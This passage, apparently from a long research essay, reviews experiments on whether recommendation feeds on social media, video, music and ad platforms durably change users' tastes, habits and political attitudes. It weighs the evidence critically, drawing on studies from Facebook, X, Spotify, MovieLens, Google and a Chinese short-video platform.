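Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured "equilibrium effects", meaning that people had finished adjusting to the new feeds. They argue that users take about three months to adapt to a platform change, and that their participants had used the new feeds for three to four months by the end of the study. The three-month figure comes from a single 2019 paper and industry experience of how users respond to platforms, and feelings about a political party may not take the same time to change.

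The experiment provides little support for the claim. It ran for six months, but the last survey took place from January 10 to 20, before it ended. The previous survey was in the week before the November election, when some people had been seeing altered Facebook feeds for only eight days. The statistical model combines both surveys into one estimate, so the 0.027 SD averages early and later effects. To check for an equilibrium, the researchers would need to report the effect at each survey separately and show that it had stopped growing or shrinking.

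Even a genuine equilibrium wouldn't mean people had changed durably. Suppose an altered feed narrows someone's partisan gap by 0.3 degrees each day, and a fifth of the accumulated change wears off daily. The change levels off at 1.5 degrees, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. Another feed might narrow the gap by only 0.015 degrees a day, but permanently.

| | After 25 days | After 100 days | 30 days after the feed returns to normal |
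|---|---|---|---|
| Fast change that fades | 1.5 degrees | 1.5 degrees | Almost 0 |
| Slow change that stays | 0.4 degrees | 1.5 degrees | 1.5 degrees |

A survey on day 100 can't distinguish between these feeds. In this example, the feed that has reached equilibrium is the one whose effect will disappear. A lasting effect could also level off once everyone open to persuasion had changed their mind, but the January survey couldn't show that either.

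The team wrote in its post that the effects of an algorithmic change "are permanent, and potentially compounding". They contrasted these with the effects of one-off interventions, such as watching an ad or talking to someone, which narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees before wearing off. The advantage they describe comes from repetition, because a platform can run a ranker indefinitely. That may be enough for a company that wants less hostile users. To test Russell's claim, however, researchers need to know how much of the effect remains after the ranker stops.

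In February 2025 Stray and colleagues began removing the extension automatically, which returned everyone to the platforms' normal feeds. They had been paying participants $5 for each follow-up survey, and another that spring could have shown whether any of the change had lasted.

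## Entertainment platforms: a change in taste or a change in the platform's model of it

Entertainment platforms continuously log what people watch and hear, so a company can follow its users for months after an experiment without surveying them. But the platform's ranking model also retains data from the experiment, so a lasting difference in behavior may come from the model rather than from a change in users' tastes.

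### A campaign that told people to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should get some sleep. For a random 10 percent of users, it added a constant to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., which made them more likely to appear in the feed. The platform stopped adding the constant once a user had received one of the videos.

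Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the treated group received a reminder, against 2 percent of the control group. The treated group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign and its total use by 2.18 percent. Most of the treated group never received a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminders nearly doubled these users' late-night use.

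The difference outlasted the campaign. These figures come from a separate week-by-week calculation, which gives a slightly lower result for the campaign itself.

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | Not significant |

The reminders may have worked as intended on a few people. Among users who hadn't opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2 percent, though this result is only marginally significant.

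### How one reminder could retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues explain the increase in three stages. Before the campaign, the platform underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos, and because it rarely shows them any, it gets little data to correct the estimate. The campaign then forces a celebrity video into their feeds, and they respond well. Because of those responses, the platform keeps recommending similar videos after it stops boosting the reminders.

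In their model, θ is the share of celebrity videos that would suit a user best and λ is the share in her feed. The quality of the match is 1 − (θ − λ)². The platform starts with an estimate m₀, sets λ equal to it, and later revises the estimate to

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω is larger when the new data are more informative. Changing a live system is costly, so the platform alters the feed only if its estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

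Suppose the user's taste θ is 0.6, the platform's initial estimate m₀ is 0.4, and the threshold for changing the feed is 0.1. The platform learns little from ordinary viewing, so ω is 0.2. The estimate rises only to 0.44, and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.6, the estimate rises to 0.52 and the feed changes. The match between the feed and the user's taste improves from 0.96 to 0.99, and the user watches more.

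The model holds the user's taste, θ, fixed, so it explains Dana's viewing as the result of a change in the platform's estimate of that taste. Because the model assumes this explanation, the evidence for it has to come from the data.

### Did the feed change, or the viewer?

The platform logged both what it recommended and what people played, so Luo and colleagues could examine the two separately. They scored each of 38 categories by how often it had appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of people who liked such videos. High-scoring categories took up more of the treated group's feeds, and the increase lasted through the eight weeks after the campaign.

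People also played a larger fraction of what the platform recommended in almost every category, and this increase had no clear relationship to the celebrity scores. Luo and colleagues argue that if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become keener on celebrity-related videos in particular. They think the platform had instead become better at picking individual videos within each category.

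That is possible, but you'd also expect a general rise in willingness to watch if the viewers themselves had changed. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform. Their best evidence against it is that the treated group didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video ranking system doesn't control. But a stronger habit of scrolling through short videos wouldn't necessarily lead someone to watch more live streams.

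The categories that grew are also a little odd. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03 to 2.04 percent of recommendations and games from 3.92 to 4.07 percent. Astrology and anime also gained share, while books, cars and farming lost it. Most people in the group never saw a reminder, so the changes among those who did would be larger than these averages, but games would still have gained far more than celebrity entertainment. One possible reason is that late-night feeds contain more games and anime all year. If so, people who stayed up later would have received more of both even if the ranking model had not changed.

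In another test, Luo and colleagues divided users by how much celebrity content they were getting before the campaign. They expected the most change in the middle of the range, where the platform's model of people's tastes would be least certain. The estimates follow that pattern, with celebrity content rising by 1.1 and 1.7 percent in the two middle groups and not at all in the top one, but none of the differences from the top group is statistically significant.

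It is also hard to see how the platform could learn so much from one reminder. The average user watches about 120 videos a day for at least five seconds each, so a single reminder would be roughly one in a thousand of the videos watched during the campaign. The platform would have to follow it with similar videos and learn from the user's responses to those.

The same objection is even stronger against a change of taste, since a clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to change what anyone enjoys for two months. Something must have amplified the clip's effect, and the recommender, which adjusts to every swipe, is a good candidate. An updated model is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the lasting increase. A new late-night habit could still explain part of it, because some people had spent a week staying up later than usual by the end of the campaign.

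The platform could have determined the cause of the extra viewing by leaving the campaign week's data out of the ranking model for a random half of the treated users. The extra viewing would have continued in that half if the users had changed, and disappeared if the updated model was responsible. Luo and colleagues had no such group, nor one that started again with empty accounts.

### Podcasts after the shelf came down

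*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the app. All of them got a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half, a model chose the podcasts using their music history. The others got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country.

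Personalized recommendations increased podcast plays by 29 percent, mostly because more people tried a podcast at all. They also narrowed what people listened to. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ s_c ln s_c

where s_c is the share of a person's plays that come from category c, such as comedy or true crime. H is 0 for someone who plays only one category and 0.69 for someone who divides her plays evenly between two. Among people who played any podcasts, average entropy was 11.5 percent lower with personalized recommendations, while the differences between listeners grew by 6 percent.

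The effects reached parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered. Plays that began away from the home screen, such as in search or a user's own library, rose by 10 percent and were about 3 percent less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect people's preferences. A simpler possibility is that users found a podcast through a recommendation and later played the next episode from their library, with no change in taste.

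Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until mid-July and found that the large effects, both on the home screen and elsewhere, shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared. This favors the simpler reading.

This is some of the best evidence from a commercial platform on removing recommendations, but the groups can be compared cleanly for only a short time. Spotify removed the shelf after the experiment, then gave the personalized version to all users in late May. Because the control group then received the treatment too, the gap between the groups would have closed even if the first two weeks had changed people's tastes. Exposure was also limited, because the shelf disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effects of years of personalized listening.

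### An hour of electronic music

Smaller studies have asked people about their tastes directly. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't know much electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants heard a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks, an hour of music in total. One group heard 20 styles and the other heard only trance. Participants answered the same questions again four weeks after the recommendations stopped.

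At the end of the listening period, people were slightly more open to electronic music than at the start (p = 0.05). Four weeks later the increase was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Hearing 20 styles made people more curious than hearing only trance did, as measured by how often they opened the optional playlists, but it didn't make them more open to electronic music.

The lasting change was mostly in what participants knew. Before the study, 79 percent of the group that heard many styles disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. During the study they heard some styles that do use such instruments, and afterward only about half disagreed. The figure was much the same a month later.

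Participants' unconscious associations with the genre, measured with a reaction test, also moved toward neutral and stayed there. This result is weak because people's scores on the test varied a lot from one occasion to the next, and extreme scores on an unstable test tend to move toward the middle even if the music has no effect. The study also had no group that went without recommendations, so it can't show how much would have changed anyway.

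*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) measured taste outside the tool that made the recommendations. People picked an unfamiliar genre to explore with the researchers' tool, and over six weeks the top tracks on their Spotify profiles moved somewhat closer to that genre. This is closer to the fixed-menu test than data from a feed's own log. But participants chose the genre themselves, so some people's tastes were probably already moving toward it. Spotify's own recommender could also have responded to the new listening by supplying more of the same music.

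Even a clean result of this kind might reflect people discovering their tastes rather than changing them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers whose tastes are fixed but who have to discover them by trying things. Their choices can shift, and even contradict each other, as though their preferences were changing. What they learn depends on the mix of things they are offered. A listener whose feed contains only fast, loud songs can't tell whether she likes the speed or the volume, however many she hears. If a recommender then plays her a slow, loud song, she may choose differently for the rest of her life even though her taste hasn't changed.

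This would count as a durable change under the fixed-menu test, but it isn't the kind Russell described. Researchers haven't established how often either kind happens. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence on loops that reinforce people's preferences as mixed and inconclusive.

### What a recommendation adds to seeing a title

MovieLens is a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them, and its users rate what they have watched elsewhere. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) used it in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* to separate the effect of noticing a film from the effect of having it recommended. They took the 750 unwatched films that the site rated highest for each user and divided them at random into three sets. The site could recommend films from the first set, asked users about films from the second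 without recommending them, and did neither with the third. About 1,000 users took part for roughly six months.

| | Chance that the user watched a given film |
|---|---|
| Neither asked about nor recommended | 1.2% |
| Asked about only | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

Recommending a film more than doubled the chance that people watched it, while just showing them the title had little effect. To find out why, Aridor and colleagues asked people to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen and to say how sure they were. When people were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their predicted rating closer to the site's. It also led many of them to open the film's page and read more.

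These are changes in belief about particular films. If recommendations had altered a broader taste, the effect might have reached similar films too, but Aridor and colleagues found no such spillover. They did find some spillover from watching a film, which teaches people something about others like it. They didn't test whether any change in taste lasted after the recommendations stopped.

### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

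MovieLens shows users its predicted rating beside each film. Adomavicius and colleagues reported in 2013 that showing people predicted ratings shifts their own ratings toward the predictions, an effect called anchoring. Porcaro and colleagues cite that work as evidence that recommendations can manipulate people's preference ratings. The MovieLens experiment found a similar effect in the field, but on the ratings people expected to give films they hadn't yet watched, so it isn't a direct replication.

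A changed rating does not necessarily reflect a changed taste. Suppose a woman watches a film she would rate 3 stars if nobody had told her anything about it. The site predicts 4.5 stars, and after seeing that prediction she rates the film 3.45, three-tenths of the way from 3 to 4.5. She may have enjoyed the film as much as she otherwise would have but been unsure what rating to give it. Or she may have enjoyed it more because she expected it to be good, as people enjoy wine more when they think it is expensive. Neither explanation implies that she will choose a similar film next month. Testing whether she does would require a later fixed-menu test with the site's predictions hidden.

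Anchoring can still distort the platform's model of her taste. The site's prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but her rating makes the error look like 1.05. When the site retrains on that rating, its model will overestimate how much she likes such films. The site may then recommend more of them, and its records will seem to confirm the overestimate. Porcaro and colleagues describe a simulation by Zhou and colleagues in which ratings distorted in this way could make the recommended items less diverse overall.

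### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Measures of variety can also suggest a change in taste where there is none. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar pointed out that recommenders can lead each person to new products while leading everybody to the same ones. Holtz and colleagues illustrate this with an example of four users and four items.

| | Before recommendations | After recommendations |
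|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A, A | A, B |
| User 2 | B, B | A, B |
| User 3 | C, C | A, B |
| User 4 | D, D | A, B |
| Average entropy per person | 0 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of all plays together | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Each user now plays two podcasts instead of one, but the group plays two in total instead of four. Users 3 and 4 may still like C and D best, so their tastes may not have converged.

Lee and Hosanagar, in *Impact of Recommender Systems*, found in field experiments on shopping that recommendations based on what similar customers bought led individuals to discover and buy a wider variety of products, but pushed them toward the same popular ones.

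Spotify's experiment produced the opposite result, with less variety for each listener and more difference between listeners. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The baseline probably matters too, because Spotify's control group already had recommendations, which were the same for everyone of a given age group, gender and country. Replacing shared recommendations with personal ones will make people's choices less similar, while adding recommendations to a shop that had none can make them more similar.

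Results can also depend on whether researchers compare people at one moment or follow them over time. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using data from Amazon and the music-tracking service Last.fm. Each simulated user took a recommended item with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently, and the recommender was retrained on these choices at regular intervals. At the end of the simulation, users who followed recommendations more often tended to have more varied consumption. But the variety of each individual's consumption fell over time with every recommender tested.

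Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in variety illusory. That may be too strong, since people who followed more recommendations ended up with more variety than those who followed fewer. The recommender also may not be the only cause of the decline over time. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80 percent of their options were items that were already popular or that they had consumed before, a rule that could narrow their choices even without recommendations. In their study, following recommendations more often mainly changed how varied people's consumption was and had little effect on how it developed afterward.

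## Short-term engagement against long-term value to the user

Entertainment platforms judge their recommendations mostly by plays and watch time, but people sometimes watch more than they would like to. Someone can open a video app to watch for ten minutes, stay for an hour and regret it, even though her tastes haven't changed. If this keeps happening, she may delete the app or ignore much of what it shows her. These reactions reduce engagement, whereas Russell's claim is about changes in users that increase it.

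### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the user as two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item in front of her, and a deliberative self judges whether the visit is worth her time. The paper treats the deliberative self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, though the guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away. The platform in their model also tries to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

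While the user's deliberative self is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next item whether she wants to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after snacks that make you want one more.

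On average, she gets value from 1/(1 − q) items. Then she would like to leave, but impulse keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and cost her W each. So for an average visit,

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. This invented example sets v at 1.3 and W at 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Value to her |
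|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 2.0 |
| More moreish still | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| At her limit | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 0 |
| Past her limit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| More interesting instead | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 3.9 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, her visits get 30 percent longer while their value to her falls to zero. In the last row, the content keeps her deliberative self interested for longer. Those visits are also 13 items long, but they are worth more to her than her original visits. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two cases apart.

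Some moreishness can be good for the user. Suppose gripping items are also better, so that v rises by 0.4 times p. The value of a visit then rises from 3.0 to 4.0 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero when p reaches about 0.87, which is also where her visits are longest, at 16.5 items.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's preferences stay the same. The paper distinguishes moreishness from addiction because models of addiction also let past consumption change what a person gets from future consumption. Regret about time spent on a feed is therefore not evidence that the feed has changed what anyone wants.

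The user in this model also knows what a visit will be worth, so she quits at the right moment. A user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is 0.8 expects a value of 2 and gets −1. She will keep coming back until she realizes her mistake.

### Learning to ignore ads

Google ran experiments in which it switched a treatment on and then off again, which was not done with the algorithm in the 2023 experiment on X. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines whether the ads on Google's search page change people's willingness to click on later ads. A fall in that willingness is called ad blindness, and a rise is called sightedness.

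Researchers showed a random group of users a different version of the ads from everyone else, usually for about three months, and then put everyone back on the same version. Any difference in how often the two groups clicked after that came from what they had seen before.

Hohnhold and colleagues also measured the change as it happened. Each day they showed the altered ads to a new group of users who normally saw the standard ads, and compared them with a group that had been seeing the altered ads for weeks. The gap between the groups grew quickly at first and then leveled off, following a roughly exponential curve.

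An invented example shows how this can turn a profitable change into a bad one. A page has two ads, and people click each in 5 percent of searches, which makes 10 clicks per 100 searches. Google adds a third ad, and people click each one in 4.5 percent of searches, for a total of 13.5 clicks. Over the next few months, users become 30 percent less willing to click any ad, and the total falls to about 9.5. If Google had relied on a two-week test, it would have kept the third ad because clicks had risen.

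Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether people became more or less likely to click on ads depended largely on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Quality means how relevant an ad was and how good the page behind it was. Because of these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to put more weight on how satisfied people were after clicking, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half.

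This change in people outlasted the exposure, and it was measured on a live commercial system with a proper comparison. It is probably best described as learning. Users found out that the ads were often a waste of time (or, with better ads, that they weren't) and acted accordingly. One weakness is that Google tracked browser cookies, so people who cleared them dropped out of the study. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, because it's hard to see why ad quality would predict who clears their cookies.

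Ads don't always put people off a platform. In a Facebook experiment that began in 2013, a random group of users got no ads in their news feeds. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, the registered study of that experiment, found no significant difference in how much users with and without ads valued Facebook.

### Gains that turn into losses

Facebook had a similar experience with notifications. Its data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), sent some users only a few of the most relevant notifications. These users visited less at first, but their usage gradually recovered, and after a year they were using Facebook more than the comparison group. The data scientists believe that people who got fewer interruptions came to open the app more often of their own accord. Another possibility is that some people in the comparison group got fed up and turned their notifications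 off, which would keep reducing their visits long afterward.

Meta (2022) later applied a related idea to Instagram, sending fewer notifications to very active users who were likely to see the content anyway.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes more cases. The paper came out of a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and its public evidence comes from company posts, research papers and leaked Facebook documents. The table shows the clearest reversals next to the notification test.

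| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality signals, such as clickbait detection, from a random group's ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after 1 month | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after 3 months |
| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012 | Fewer clicks in the short term | Higher retention in the long term |
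| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Fewer visits at first | More use after 1 year |

Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After three weeks, the YouTube test still showed an effect in the wrong direction, as did the Facebook ranking test after one month. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix (2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that it is hard to convince anyone to accept worse metrics now for a benefit in two years.

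Nobody knows how typical these cases are, because people retell the experiments whose results reversed more often than the many whose early and late results agreed. The Facebook ranking result also doesn't show what happened to the users. They may have learned to distrust the posts, as Google's users did with ads, or gradually left because the product was worse.

Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform, so it does not backfire in general. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a study published in 2022 found that they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

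Jonathan Stray, another co-author, told Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That's a fair presumption, though people can also return out of habit.

### What people click and what they say they want

If engagement were a good guide to what users want, users would prefer the posts an engagement-based feed selects. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the top ten tweets from each user's ranked feed with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

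People rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they rated its political choices lower (by 0.18 SD). Its choices were angrier (by 0.47 SD) and more hostile to the other party (by 0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that party.

Overall, the algorithm matched what people wanted slightly better than no algorithm did, but it did worse on politics. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after each tweet and note that the effects on how people saw the other party may not last.

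Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closer to testing the two selves directly. They trained one model to predict which news articles a person would actually want to read, and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They gave each of 6,488 new participants a single recommendation, chosen by one of the models or at random. These are the results for the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed.

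| | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the tempting articles more, so it isn't obvious that a service should always recommend what their ideal selves would choose. Judging by the last row, a service could lose some goodwill by catering to temptation, but the difference is small, and people who have read one article for a study may not predict well whether they'd come back.

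### Replying to what you dislike

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of asking about individual posts. In fall 2024 the researchers recruited 715 American X users, who completed a standard questionnaire on 19 values such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed. The researchers then checked which of those posts X had promoted into the "For You" feed.

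Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The correlation between people's values and those that X promoted was −0.15. It was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues think replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such match, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so if people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm will show them more of those posts. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the study, says platforms misread angry engagement as a desire for more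 of the same.

There is little evidence for the loop itself. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, and the personal engagement data contain only 961 labeled actions by 149 people. If the same share applies there, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism causally.

Better support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Gault reports that, after the study came out, Bier said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. According to Bier, X had recently boosted the reply predictor 15-fold for posts by friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier didn't publish supporting data, but he admitted that replying angrily to posts brought people more of them.

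People can want to read posts that don't match their values. X promoted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. A woman who puts caring first may still want to read about a burglary on her street. That may be why Epstein and colleagues found a negative correlation across all posts, while Milli and colleagues, who asked people directly, found a slight preference for the algorithm's choices.

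If angry replies do work like this, the platform has misjudged its users, as the host with the chips did, without changing what they want. The person replying disliked that kind of post before the algorithm showed it to her and still dislikes it afterward.

Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets that way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

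### The price of hiding toxic posts

A platform might lose money by showing people fewer posts they regret seeing. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Stalinski and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. This group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. What they posted also became less toxic.

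In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found signs that toxic content makes people curious, and that what draws people in isn't necessarily good for them. This fits the two-selves model, in which removing moreish items makes visits shorter and more worthwhile.

The results don't quite match those of Piccardi and colleagues, who moved hostile posts down people's X feeds for ten days and found no significant change in time spent. But hiding all toxic content is a bigger intervention than demoting partisan hostility, and six weeks gives people longer to react.

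Six weeks may still be too short to measure what a platform would eventually lose. YouTube's test with trashy videos looked like a loss after three weeks but a gain after three months.

### Habit

Most of the changes so far either did not affect what people wanted or made people less receptive to the platform. But habit can make a person who uses a feed today want to use it more tomorrow.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They offered a random group money to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. While the offer lasted, the group used them 56 minutes a day less than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

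About a third of the effect therefore remained after the payments ended, but it was shrinking. If it continued to shrink at the same rate, it would halve every four or five weeks, leaving only about 2 minutes after another three months. Two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, but they are more consistent with a habit that weakens over a few months than with a permanent change.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave another group a tool for setting daily limits on their own use, with no payment for sticking to them. People used it and cut their time by 22 minutes a day. Someone whose choices in the moment already matched her plans would have no use for such a tool. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. They also found that people are partly unaware of these problems and tend not to account for habit formation. This weakens the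 idea that users will leave when a feed stops being worth their time, since the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves only because she understands her own self-control problems.

The 2020 deactivation experiment also supports this, since people used Facebook less after they returned to it. That drop might have happened because the ranking system had no data from their time away. This explanation is less convincing for *Digital Addiction*, because people kept using the apps throughout and the usage total included web browsers, where no single ranking system chooses the content.

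Some of the lasting drop could have other causes. People who wanted the money may have deleted an app or turned off its notifications, then never got around to reversing it. As with the follow lists on X, the lasting change would then be in their settings rather than in what they want. Others may have discovered that they were happier with less. But habits can form through repetition alone, and people open these apps many times a day. The experimental evidence that a feed can durably change people's urge to open it is stronger than the evidence for lasting changes in any taste or political opinion.

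These experiments found a habit of using the apps more than a habit of watching particular content. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to spend fewer minutes on their apps, regardless of content, and didn't change anyone's recommendations. Suppose Dana gets into the habit of opening her video app at breakfast and goes from 100 videos a week to 130. If 10 percent of the videos she watches are political, and neither her tastes nor the feed's mix changes, she'll watch 13 political videos a week instead of 10. A habit of watching politics would also raise the percentage, and neither experiment measured that kind of change.

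*Digital Addiction* used payments to change people's use, so it didn't test whether ranking creates the habit. A feed that holds people longer seems likely to strengthen it, and the continuing decline in Facebook's 2018 test is what you'd expect if a habit slowly weakens on a duller feed. To show that ranking creates the habit, a platform would have to give some new users a more engaging feed for a few months, then put everyone on the same feed and see whether those users still opened the app more often.

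### Changes that cost the optimizer and changes that pay it

Ad blindness and habit both outlast the exposure that caused them, but they have opposite effects on how much engagement the system gets later. Shown the same feed a few months later, a person would engage with it less if she had learned to ignore its ads, and more if she had formed a habit or her interests had narrowed in the way Russell describes.

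Evidence that a platform has durably changed its users is not enough to support Russell's argument. Optimization favors forming habits and disfavors teaching users to ignore what they are shown, provided that training or testing runs long enough to detect either effect.

Long-horizon training takes into account how recommendations affect users later. This made recommenders more manipulative in simulations, but it can also improve their behavior. A system trained only to get the next click is neither rewarded for building a habit nor penalized for clickbait that will drive people away next year. In the cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected, users disliked what they were getting, and optimizing for the longer term favored fewer trashy videos and less clickbait. Where users are content to form a habit, it would favor strengthening that habit.

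Platforms have less reason to change when users regret their visits than when they leave, because regret may not show up in the data. The user with a moreishness of 0.7 gets less than a quarter of the value she started with, but she still visits, and her visits are longer. Many platforms survey their users. Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube trains models to predict how people would answer its surveys. But these predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers was typically around 0.2.

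A platform that tracks when users leave may still serve them poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only how moreish its content is, the setting that maximizes engagement gives the user exactly zero value. A platform that learned from every departure would make its content less moreish only until people stopped leaving, and they would still get almost nothing from their visits.

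A platform's average click rate can also rise because users leave. Suppose half of 100 users click on 20 percent of what they see and the other half click on 60 percent, for an average of 40 percent. If the less interested half leaves, the average rises to 60 percent, though the platform has lost a quarter of its clicks. Something similar happened in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, which drove away the users whose behavior was hard to predict. A team that judged its ranking by clicks per post shown would count the higher average as a success, and might well believe that its users had come to like the feed more.

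## What null and small results can rule out

Most experiments on social media feeds found small changes in political attitudes, or none distinguishable from zero. How much such a result rules out depends on how many people took part, how long the study ran and whose feeds it changed. In this table, a positive number for X's own feeds means more conservative opinions.

| Experiment | What changed | How long | Main effect on attitudes | Measured after the treatment ended? |
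|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No significant change | No |
| Guess and colleagues | No reshares on Facebook | 3 months | No significant change | No |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | 7 of 8 estimates within 0.03 SD of zero | No |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | No political ads | 6 weeks | No detectable change | Yes, within about 2 weeks |
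| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook or Instagram account | 5 weeks longer than the comparison group | Affective polarization down 0.03 SD, not significant after correction | Yes, up to 7 weeks later |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | +0.12 SD | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | +0.02 SD, not significant | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down or up | 7 days | Warmth toward the other party +2.1 or −2.5 degrees | Yes, the next day |
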